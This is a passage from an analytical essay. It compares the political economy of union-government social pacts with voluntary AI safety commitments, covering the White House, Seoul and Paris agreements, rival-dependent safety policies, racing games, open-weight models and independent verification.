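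Colombo and his co-authors tested the model on 21 OECD countries from 1970 to 2005. They used a logit regression, which estimates how each condition changes the odds of a pact in a given year. They excluded years in which an earlier pact was still in force and no new one was made. In their main estimate, an extra percentage point of inflation in the previous year raises the odds by about 19 per cent. If that inflation were five points higher, a country's chance of a pact would rise from 10 per cent to about 21 per cent. Pacts were also more likely where other political bodies could block the government, where social unrest was greater, and where union confederations had more authority over their members.

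Election years made no clear difference, but each additional year a government had been in office raised the odds by about 17 per cent. The researchers take long tenure as a sign of weakness, because long-serving governments are more likely to fall soon. But they may also have had more time to win the unions' trust, and the regression cannot separate the two explanations.

Some of the other results are less firm than they look. The researchers conclude that inflation was a major cause of pacts only before 1990, but its estimated effect is about the same size in both periods, with a much larger margin of error in the second. Unemployment matters only after they adjust for ethnic diversity, their rough measure of voters' dislike of redistribution. It has no clear effect when they compare each country only with itself over time.

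Baccaro and Simoni (2008), in *Policy Concertation in Europe*, asked when governments formally invite unions and employers to negotiate. They read monthly reports on 15 European countries from 1974 to 2003 and recorded each government's approach to wages and to welfare policy. In an average year, about 12 of the 15 governments sought negotiations on at least one of the two. The share seeking to negotiate wages fell from 83 per cent in 1977 to 40 per cent in 1995, then rose to 73 per cent in 2003.

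They then examined four sharp changes of course. Ireland's minority government turned to national wage bargaining in 1987, whereas Margaret Thatcher's government, with a secure majority, abandoned it in Britain. In Italy, Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to cut pensions without the unions in 1994 and had to drop the plan after huge demonstrations. The next government, which had no clear majority of its own, negotiated a reform with the unions in 1995. In Austria, more than a quarter of the Social Democrats' members of parliament had been union officials, which made it hard for their coalition to overrule the unions on pensions. A new coalition without the Social Democrats overruled them in 2000, and again in 2003 despite strikes and demonstrations by a million people.

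Baccaro and Simoni conclude that governments negotiate when they are politically weak and face unions that have lost members but can still cause serious trouble. They found little sign that employers' wishes or tight monetary policy determined whether governments negotiated. Irish employers preferred local bargaining in 1987, and Austria's central bank had followed a strict policy for nearly two decades before the government stopped consulting the unions. A weakness of the argument is that it says Britain's government did not negotiate because the unions were too strong, while Austria's stopped because they were perhaps too weak. With only four cases, it is easy to choose a description of the unions that fits each outcome afterwards.

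Other researchers look for combinations of conditions that lead to pacts. Avdagic (2010), in *When Are Concerted Reforms Feasible?*, compared 14 Western European countries using fuzzy-set analysis, which scores each country from 0 to 1 on how far it meets each condition. A country's score for a combination is the lowest of its scores on the individual conditions, so one that scores 0.8 for a weak government and 0.6 for moderately strong unions scores 0.6 for having both. If countries with high scores on a combination nearly always have pacts, the combination counts as sufficient. The method suits small samples, but the results depend on how the researcher assigns the scores.

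Comparisons of many countries have found that economic trouble leads to pacts only under particular political conditions. In 1996, for example, South Africa's government responded to a run on its currency with its own stabilisation programme instead of a pact (Baccaro, 2006, *The Political Economy of Social Concertation*). Compston (2003) lists a shared understanding of the economy as one condition for negotiated policy. Avdagic, Rhodes and Visser, in a book of case studies on European pacts, accept that the parties needed some common view of the problem but conclude that interests and power drove the agreements.

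### Coalitions of the weak and the moderate

Theorists in the 1970s and 1980s expected pacts to depend on a few large, hierarchical organisations, and Olson's argument about encompassing groups gives a reason for this. In *Social pacts as coalitions of ‘weak’ and ‘moderate’*, Baccaro and Lim (2006) studied pacts signed without unions of that kind in Ireland in 1987, Italy in the early 1990s and South Korea in 1998. Each country had an economic crisis, and its government, too weak to deal with the crisis alone, found allies among moderate union leaders. Those leaders then had to win an argument inside their own movement.

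In Ireland, most of the 56 unions at a special conference opposed the 1987 pact. Craft unions in the private sector thought they could do better by bargaining with profitable firms, much as Swedish metalworkers had. But larger unions had more delegates and each union voted as a bloc, so the pact passed by 181 votes to 114. Members of the largest union, which had 48 delegates, had backed the pact by a margin of only 400 votes. If they had voted against it, the conference would have rejected the pact by 162 to 133.

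Italian factory councils had wrecked earlier national agreements through strikes and protests. In 1993 the union confederations put a wage agreement to a vote of about 1.5 million workers, and 68 per cent approved it. Two years later, 64 per cent of 4.5 million voters accepted the pension reform. Opponents had been better at bringing people out on strike, but in a ballot each militant had only one vote. Losing a fair vote also made it harder for them to justify further resistance.

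South Korea's pact made layoffs easier and gave teachers the right to organise. Three days after the signing, delegates of the more militant union confederation rejected it by 184 votes to 88, and the confederation's leaders resigned. Workers did not vote on the pact themselves. The unions at the country's largest conglomerates increasingly dominated the confederation, which left the national talks for good in 1999. These unions were used to protecting their members through company bargaining and strikes, so their members had a better alternative to a national deal than workers in small firms did.

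Baccaro and Lim attribute much of the difference to the voting rules. Their explanation is plausible, but Korea differed in other ways. Unemployment rose from 2.6 per cent to 6.8 per cent within about six months, and the government weakened several promises it had made to the unions. All three countries signed a pact, and the study deals only briefly with countries that did not.

The cases show that a divided union movement can sign a pact, and in Ireland and Italy it could also keep one going for years. This is compatible with the finding in *Reinterpreting social pacts* that confederations with more authority over their members sign more often, because that authority can come from a vote as well as from control of the strike fund, and because the regression describes an average tendency that allows exceptions. The paper also found pacts more likely where union agreements covered more workers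 but less likely where more workers belonged to unions, so a confederation may need to speak for many workers without enrolling most of them.

Baccaro and Lim found that employers mattered more for how long pacts lasted than for whether they began. Irish employers came to support the pact once they saw that it held wages down. Italian employers never gained as much, and when a centre-right government won a large majority in 2001, they lobbied it for looser labour laws instead.

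### Is the middle the worst place to be?

The best-known claim about the effects of central bargaining comes from Calmfors and Driffill's *Bargaining structure, corporatism and macroeconomic performance* (1988). The paper compares rich countries and argues that unemployment tends to be low where unions bargain either nationally or firm by firm, and highest where they bargain by industry, so a graph of unemployment against centralisation would have a hump in the middle.

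*The Economic Performance of Different Bargaining Institutions* (Moene and Wallerstein, 1993) explains the reasoning with a model. To illustrate, suppose a union wins a 10 per cent wage rise. A single firm in a competitive market cannot raise its price. A whole industry can raise its prices by 6 per cent, but its products make up only 5 per cent of household spending. If every industry gives the same wage rise, all prices go up by 6 per cent.

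| Level of bargaining | Rise in the employer's price | Rise in the cost of living | Workers' real gain | Rise in the employer's real labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| One industry | 6% | 0.3% | 9.7% | 4% |
| Whole country | 6% | 6% | 4% | 4% |

Employers cut jobs when their real labour cost (last column) rises. In a single firm or a whole country, a 1 per cent real gain for workers raises that cost by 1 per cent. At industry level it raises the cost by only about 0.4 per cent, because customers elsewhere pay for most of the gain. An industry union therefore has less reason to restrain its wage demands. When unions in every industry act this way, prices rise and jobs are lost in all of them.

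Trade weakens this effect. If foreign competition keeps an industry from raising its prices by more than 1 per cent, its real labour cost rises by 9 per cent, and its union has almost as much reason for restraint as a union in one firm. Imports also make national bargaining less restrained. If households spend 30 per cent of their money on imports whose prices do not change, the cost of living under national bargaining rises by 4.2 per cent instead of 6. Real wages then rise by 5.8 per cent, while employers' real labour cost still rises by only 4 per cent. *Centralisation of Wage Bargaining and Macroeconomic Performance* (Calmfors, 1993) therefore predicts a lower hump in economies that trade a lot.

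The evidence for the hump is mixed. Moene and Wallerstein list many early studies that found a simple advantage for central bargaining, and only a few that found the hump. Other researchers they cite found that results depended on the match between unions and government, and were good where centralised unions faced social democrats or decentralised unions faced conservatives. Pastore and Shorman (2018) grouped European countries by centralisation and found a hump in both real wages and unemployment.

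Data from a small number of countries can fit several of these patterns at once, and the results also depend on the years studied. In the nine members of the European Community, average unemployment passed 10 per cent in the early 1980s. In the five countries of the European Free Trade Association, several of which bargained centrally, it stayed below 3.5 per cent throughout the 1970s and 1980s. After 1991, unemployment in many of these five rose to the levels found in the rest of Western Europe. A study that ended in 1990 would therefore make central bargaining look more effective than one that included later years.

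In statistical work on OECD countries, Baccaro finds that coordinated bargaining goes with slower wage growth, but that its link with lower unemployment is much less reliable. This claim is more modest than the hump hypothesis and fits the evidence better. It also fits the Australian estimates, in which the effect on wages was easier to establish than the number of jobs that followed.

Calmfors adds that central bargaining helps to restrain the general level of wages but makes it harder to change one group's pay relative to another's. It is therefore more useful after a jump in oil prices, which makes nearly everybody poorer and requires general restraint, than after the introduction of a machine that makes programmers scarce and assemblers plentiful. In the second case relative pay needs to change, which a uniform national rise prevents.

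### The crisis after 2008

The recession that began in 2008 gave governments strong reason to seek support for painful measures. If pressure alone led to pacts, the worst-hit countries should have signed the most. *The Role of Social Partners in Managing Europe’s Great Recession* (Ebbinghaus and Weishaupt, 2022) covers the governments that held office in 29 European countries between 2008 and 2015, combining a fuzzy-set comparison with eight detailed country studies. Its count includes any serious attempt to involve unions and employers in policy, whether or not a pact resulted.

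The governments under the greatest pressure seldom negotiated, with Portugal as the main exception. Lenders had limited what these governments could offer, and workers had already made repeated concessions in the early 2000s. Governments in milder recessions negotiated more often, if political conditions and labour institutions favoured it. Before it joined the euro, Slovenia let its currency fall gradually to keep exports competitive, while the unions accepted limits on pay. Afterwards it could no longer lower its exchange rate, and cooperation with the unions weakened.

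These results do not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that instability makes pacts more likely. Moderate pressure makes a fight with the unions more damaging, while extreme pressure can leave a government with nothing to offer them in a deal. The regression's data, from 1970 to 2005, include few crises as severe as the one that followed, so its estimates are a poor guide to such conditions.

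The comparison also gives little evidence that long cooperation makes parties keep cooperating out of habit. In 2008 Baccaro and Simoni saw no sign that Irish partnership would end soon, but it broke down the following year. In a foreword to Ebbinghaus and Weishaupt's book, Visser reports that successful pact negotiations have become less common across the OECD and that the parties have to build each agreement afresh. Cooperation in Denmark, the Netherlands and German industry was steadier, at least in the short run, because it rested on established routines in particular fields rather than on one grand bargain.

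### Why raw comparisons mislead

Governments often seek a pact because things are going badly, so countries with pacts may look worse than countries without them even if the pacts help. Suppose a pact always lowers unemployment by one percentage point. Without a pact, ten countries in crisis would have 10 per cent unemployment and ten calmer countries would have 5 per cent. If eight of the crisis countries sign but only two of the calmer ones do, average unemployment will be 8 per cent in the countries with pacts and 6 per cent in those without.

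| | Countries with a pact | Countries without a pact |
|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 8 countries, 9% unemployment | 2 countries, 10% unemployment |
| Calm | 2 countries, 4% unemployment | 8 countries, 5% unemployment |
| Average unemployment | 8% | 6% |

Judging by the averages, pacts appear to raise unemployment by two points. This overstates the effect by three points because, even without pacts, the countries that signed would have averaged 9 per cent and the others 6. This error, called selection bias, disappears in this example when crisis countries are compared with other crisis countries, but real crises differ in ways that researchers cannot fully measure.

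Comparing a country before and after its pact tends to produce the opposite error, overstating the pact's effect. A government that signs at the bottom of a recession will usually see some recovery anyway. If unemployment falls from 10 to 7 per cent and would have fallen to 8 without the pact, the pact reduced it by one percentage point, not three. *Reinterpreting social pacts* suggests that the Dutch pact of 1982, the Irish one of 1987 and the Italian one of 1993 arguably began economic turnarounds. Its regressions explain why governments sign pacts but do not test whether these pacts began the turnarounds.

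Unions and employers also decide which pacts go ahead. In 16 Western European countries between 1980 and 2006, they turned down 47 of the 157 pacts that governments offered. Comparing countries where they accepted with countries where they refused would probably make pacts look too good, even though both groups of governments wanted a deal, because unions are more likely to accept when they trust the government and expect the deal to work. Chapman's forecasts for the Australian Accord at least don't depend on comparing unlike countries.

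Siegel concludes that pacts are neither necessary nor sufficient for successful welfare reform. Some governments reform without them, and some pacts achieve little. Pacts may still help on average, but none of the studies here measures that effect convincingly.

### Technology is missing from the data

The studies measure politics fairly well, trade roughly, and technology hardly at all. In *Reinterpreting social pacts*, countries that trade more sign fewer pacts, but the estimate is imprecise and becomes statistically insignificant when the researchers compare each country with itself over time. Financial pressure is prominent in studies of the years after 2008, when lenders' demands coincided with recession and changes of government.

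The regression has no variable for technology, and it adjusts for anything that affected all 21 countries in the same year. That adjustment would remove any effect that the general spread of microelectronics had on all of them alike. Technology could also affect pacts through conditions that the studies treat as separate causes. If new machines draw skilled workers out of unions, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a study may attribute the end of a pact to weaker unions without recording why they weakened.

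A proper test would require data on which workers a new technology made scarce or replaceable, when it reached them, and what they could then earn outside the agreement. National averages don't show these differences, because the same machine can strengthen one group of workers and weaken another in the same factory. Records from individual workplaces would be more useful. In Sweden, for example, researchers could check whether wage drift rose first in the engineering plants that installed programmable machine tools early, and whether those plants pressed hardest to leave the central agreement.

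## Safety commitments among AI companies and governments

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have made several agreements on how to develop powerful AI systems safely. They are much narrower than social pacts, because they do not cover wages, taxes or welfare and do not involve unions. But companies are tempted to break them for reasons similar to those that tempt unions to abandon wage restraint. A company that spends extra months testing a model gives up sales, and perhaps its lead, while its rivals share the benefit of a safer industry. None of the four main agreements penalizes companies that break their promises.

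### From the White House to Paris

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more companies joined by mid-2024. The companies promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, with help from outside experts, and to share information about risks with each other and the government. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls. The commitments had no deadlines, and the White House created no body to check whether companies kept them.

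Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent. Some companies may have had better security than they disclosed, but outsiders had no way to know.

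At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework had to state what level of risk the company considered intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model. The promise was strict, but each company set its own limit. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, counted 12 companies with published policies, so some signatories had missed the deadline.

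Governments promised less than companies did. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the European Union affirmed the importance of working together on safety research. The United States and Britain were among them, but both declined to sign a broader declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation (DW, 2025). China signed the Paris declaration, according to CNW's list of signatories (2025).

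The American government returned to voluntary commitments in September 2026, under President Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes promises of internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

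The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The next day's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI.

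The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to put in place ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They would support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories recognised the value of sharing information on serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

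| Agreement | Companies | Main promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test models and protect weights | Nobody specified |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 | Publish a framework and stop if risk is intolerable | Mainly the companies themselves |
| White House, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls and audits | Internal and outside auditors, company boards |
| Paris, November 2026 | 10 | Disclose risks and install shutdown mechanisms | Independent evaluators, where appropriate |

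Google, Meta, the United States and China stayed out of the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they were willing to make at least some voluntary promises. It is too early to judge compliance with either 2026 agreement.

### Promises that depend on rivals

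If a company stops developing a model because it is too dangerous, a less careful rival may build one anyway. Several companies have therefore made their safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do.

Anthropic's case is the best documented because the company publishes each version of its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. One executive explained that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the policy's most significant update so far.

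Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
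|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed the rivals' overall level of protection, and to delay until it does |
| One rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

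Under the demanding definition of "highly capable", Anthropic's models must be able to replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or AI must have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to accelerate it further. The first promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, the situation people worry about most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not promise to.

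Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April it said explicitly that it might pause outside the three situations. Later that month it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the test for faster AI progress. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it by as much. The promises to delay may therefore take effect later than under a broader test.

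Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its framework of February 2025, warning that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

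### How such a clause deters racing and spreads it

Clauses of this kind can discourage a rival from cutting its safeguards. With the payoffs from the earlier example of a self-enforcing pact, if a company's rivals promised to keep their safeguards unconditionally, and did so, the company could cut its own and earn 14 a period forever instead of 10. If the rivals would instead cut theirs after one period, leaving everyone with 6, a reasonably patient company does better to keep its safeguards.

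If companies respond to a suspected breach by weakening their own safeguards, a breach by one company, or even a false alarm, can lead to real breaches by others. Suppose there are five companies, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the others wrongly conclude that any given company has weakened its safeguards. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 23 per cent in the first year and 54 per cent over three years. Once companies have weakened their safeguards in response, the next company to check will find real evidence of a breach.

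Anthropic's second promise is also fragile because it requires strong evidence about every relevant rival, including companies that never signed a commitment. If there are five such rivals and each has a 90 per cent chance of providing that evidence, all five will do so only 59 per cent of the time. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Under this clause, however, a single developer with weak protections can release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows the decline in safeguards but sets no fixed minimum, because the rival's safeguards can fall further.

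How a company revises its own rules can also weaken others' resolve. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some asked why anyone else should make commitments if Anthropic could not. Anthropic's critics and supporters may both have a point. A promise the company could not have kept under pressure would have given rivals false confidence, but dropping it made the remaining promises less believable.

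### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

Whether safety commitments can work depends partly on the companies' incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by racing whatever the others do. In an assurance game, each company prefers to hold back if the others do, and races only because it fears they will not.

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a paper from December 2025 revised in November 2026, Dasdan (2026) argues that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. A company that races can capture the market if its competitors hold back, and a company that holds back may be driven out of business if its competitors race. As an example of this pressure, Dasdan reads OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a capped-profit company, and later to a public benefit corporation, as a way to raise the money it needed to compete.

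For racing to be a dilemma, everyone must also prefer general restraint to a general race, and a company that expects to win might not. Dasdan replies that an AI catastrophe would harm the winner too, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that a lead may not last. These arguments depend on how likely a catastrophe is and on whether companies weigh that risk in their decisions. Dasdan acknowledges that the second assumption is the weaker one. Dasdan also rates AI as harder to coordinate than climate change or nuclear weapons, using an index based on grades that Dasdan assigned.

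The paper concedes that AI development may not be a prisoner's dilemma. In the model of Abraham and colleagues (2025), it is a prisoner's dilemma only for some payoff values and an assurance game for others. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

A small example, not taken from any of these papers, illustrates the disagreement. Two companies each choose whether to hold back or race. A company that races against a restrained rival gains *W* = 6, and the rival loses *K* = 10 by falling behind. Each company that races also causes expected damage *D* to each company, for example from a loss of control. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both race, neither gets ahead and each loses 2*D*. The middle columns show one company's payoffs.

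| Damage *D* | Rival holds back: hold back / race | Rival races: hold back / race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 / 2 | −14 / −8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 8 | 0 / −2 | −18 / −16 | Assurance game |
| 12 | 0 / −6 | −22 / −24 | Holding back is always better |

When *D* is 4, the company races whatever its rival does. When *D* is 8, winning the race is no longer worth the added danger, but losing it is still worse than joining it. The company then holds back if the chance that its rival will do the same is at least

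(*K* − *D*)/(*K* − *W*),

which is 50 per cent when *D* is 8 and 75 per cent when *D* is 7. With five rivals, any one of which could leave it behind, and 90 per cent confidence in each, the chance that all hold back is again 59 per cent. That is enough in the first case but not in the second.

Companies may disagree about *D*. A company that thinks the danger is small will race even when it is sure that the others will not. A more worried company that knows this will also race, although it would have kept an agreement with a rival that shared its view. Research that convinces a sceptical company of the danger can therefore do more to make an agreement hold than another promise between companies that are already worried.

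Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements, but they are still hard to interpret. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow development alone, which fits either game. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals makes more sense in an assurance game, though it may just be good publicity. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up. A company that cared only about staying ahead would have little reason to give up those sales. But pausing general release does not by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally, so the company gives up less in the race than it would by pausing development.

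Repeated play can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, as it does between unions. Dasdan includes a formal result on this, but doubts that AI companies and states could detect and punish violations well enough to sustain restraint.

### Fast progress and open weights

AI has been improving so quickly that even a short breach of a safety commitment can be valuable. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) tracks models' "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's tests, which are mostly software tasks, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. It is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company that pauses for three months while a rival continues falls behind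 by a factor of nearly 1.8.

Powell's condition gives a company a reason to act before such a shift if it expects to lose more bargaining power than the parties could gain by agreeing. A leading company would rather race than wait for rivals to catch up, and a follower has little reason to accept a pause that makes the leader's advantage permanent. But a time horizon is only a rough measure of bargaining power, because customers, computing capacity and political support change more slowly.

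Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, change what each party can get without an agreement. Sebastian Raschka estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December, and that the best American one was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

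These gaps are short enough to give many users a better outside option. A business that dislikes a closed developer's prices or rules can switch to a slightly older open model, as can a government without a leading AI company of its own. Closed developers therefore lose some power to enforce limits on use. If a developer holds back a dangerous model, others may be able to download something similar within a few months unless open developers hold back too. That delay can still be valuable if people use it to repair vulnerable software.

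Comparisons of open and closed models leave out the advantage that closed developers hold in models they have not released. If those developers paused releases, open models would appear to catch up even if the real gap did not change. People who use neither kind of model but are affected by both have the fewest alternatives.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A state can also use its power against a company that wants stricter limits. Anthropic sought assurances from the US Department of Defense that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that treats a supplier as a possible danger to national security.

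*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence how its models behave is itself a security risk. The concern is reasonable, since a military that relies on a model needs to know that its supplier will not alter it during an operation. But the same concern could apply to many suppliers that update their software, and it does not explain why the Pentagon could not simply have bought from another company.

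Anthropic regards the Pentagon's designation as punishment for its position, and courts have reached different conclusions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by 2 to 1, accepting the security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

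Much of the government's strength came from being able to turn to several other companies that make advanced models. If they had all insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, use open models or build its own. But any one of them could win a contract by dropping the limits. The Pentagon is in much the same position as Ali and Liu's buyer, whose suppliers cannot hold out together when terms are secret, as they often are in military contracts.

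Because of the designation, other companies that want to limit military use must now consider the possible loss of other government business, legal costs and damage to their reputations, as well as the contract itself. In the September accord, the White House asked companies to control their own models more carefully, while the Pentagon was treating one company's control over its model as a danger. These positions are compatible if the government objects only to control that could interfere with its own use, but companies still have reason to wonder which limits it will welcome.

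### What civil society can offer or withhold

Outside groups do not take part in most of these negotiations and cannot stop a company from training a model the way dockworkers could stop a ship from unloading, but they can give or refuse approval. Four of them, including the safety organisations LawZero and SaferAI, were among the original signatories of the Paris Call. Their support helps governments present the declaration as more than a deal with industry, and the groups could withdraw that support if the promised evaluations do not happen.

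Criticism has sometimes changed a company's position. In October 2026 a draft AI bill written by Anthropic leaked, and safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and perhaps no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The critics had leverage because Anthropic presents itself as a careful company and needs people who care about safety to believe it. A company that makes no such claim has less to lose from this kind of criticism.

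Skilled employees can exert more direct pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Amodei says those companies then nearly always became more interested in the practices, and calls this process a "Race to the Top". It would increase the reward for good safeguards. However, Amodei has an interest in this account being true, and acknowledges that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field.

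Researchers who threaten to resign could lose much of their power just when it is most needed, because Anthropic's promises about rivals may take effect only once its models can replace its research staff. Employees would still know what the company was doing, so protection for whistleblowers might then matter more than the threat to leave. The governments that signed the Paris Call promised to offer secure and confidential channels for people who report serious risks.

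### What independent verification would add

Companies now do much of the checking themselves. Anthropic, for example, publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it completed one goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's safeguards against biological weapons at least as well as outside participants in its reward programme. Publishing the target in advance makes it harder to claim success after a failure, but rivals have to take Anthropic's word for the comparison.

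An independent inspector would raise the chance of catching a breach and reduce false alarms. As with wage drift, the better a company's outside option, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter a breach.

Inspectors also have to work quickly. Suppose, in the earlier example, that faster progress raises the payoff from cheating from 14 to 18, while cooperation still yields 10 and the outside option 6. If the others detect the breach after one period, cheating is worth 8.4 a period on average, and the company keeps the agreement. If detection takes two periods, cheating is worth 10.3, and the company breaks it. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on a risk report within 30 days of receiving it. Its policy also provides for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company followed its own procedures, but a year is a long time between reviews at the pace METR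 measured.

Amodei proposes a faster method, in which evaluators work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could notice a skipped test when it happens instead of reading about it months later. They could also reassure rivals without publishing technical secrets, if the rivals trust them.

That confidence depends on who chooses and pays the inspectors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the White House accord, though Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment. Anthropic's policy bars organisations with a financial stake in the company from acting as reviewers and advises against using those whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. But Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval. If an industry body or regulator assigned them instead, a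 company could not avoid a strict reviewer by hiring another.

In an assurance game, reliable evidence that the others are holding back may be enough to persuade a company to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company will keep racing even under perfect inspection unless the others can penalize it, and the only penalties available under the voluntary agreements are public criticism and retaliation. Amodei has therefore proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, slow the most advanced development, and limit how fast AI systems could improve their own successors. Such a law would bind American companies that refuse to sign voluntary agreements, but not developers in China.

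Even mentioning verification has been awkward between countries. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it among the matters that need urgent results, as does the Dutch version, but the Canadian version leaves it out. Dasdan points out that large training runs need specialised chips and data centres, which inspectors can partly observe, while developers can copy and modify software in secret. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but each government would decide for itself what to report.

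## Proposals to share the gains and losses from AI

The safety agreements do not settle who gains if AI does much of the work that people now do, or who compensates those who lose by it. In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper with suggestions on both points. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the company's own summary, includes safety measures such as audits of the most capable models. The ideas closest to a social pact concern work and income:

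- A public wealth fund would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI.
- Taxes would shift towards capital and gains from AI.
- Employers would turn higher productivity into better pay, better benefits or shorter hours.
- Cash support, training and wage insurance would expand automatically when disruption passed a set threshold.
- Workers would get formal input into how their employers use AI.

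Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the initial money would come from, which is the hardest part to agree on because whoever provides the money gives something up.

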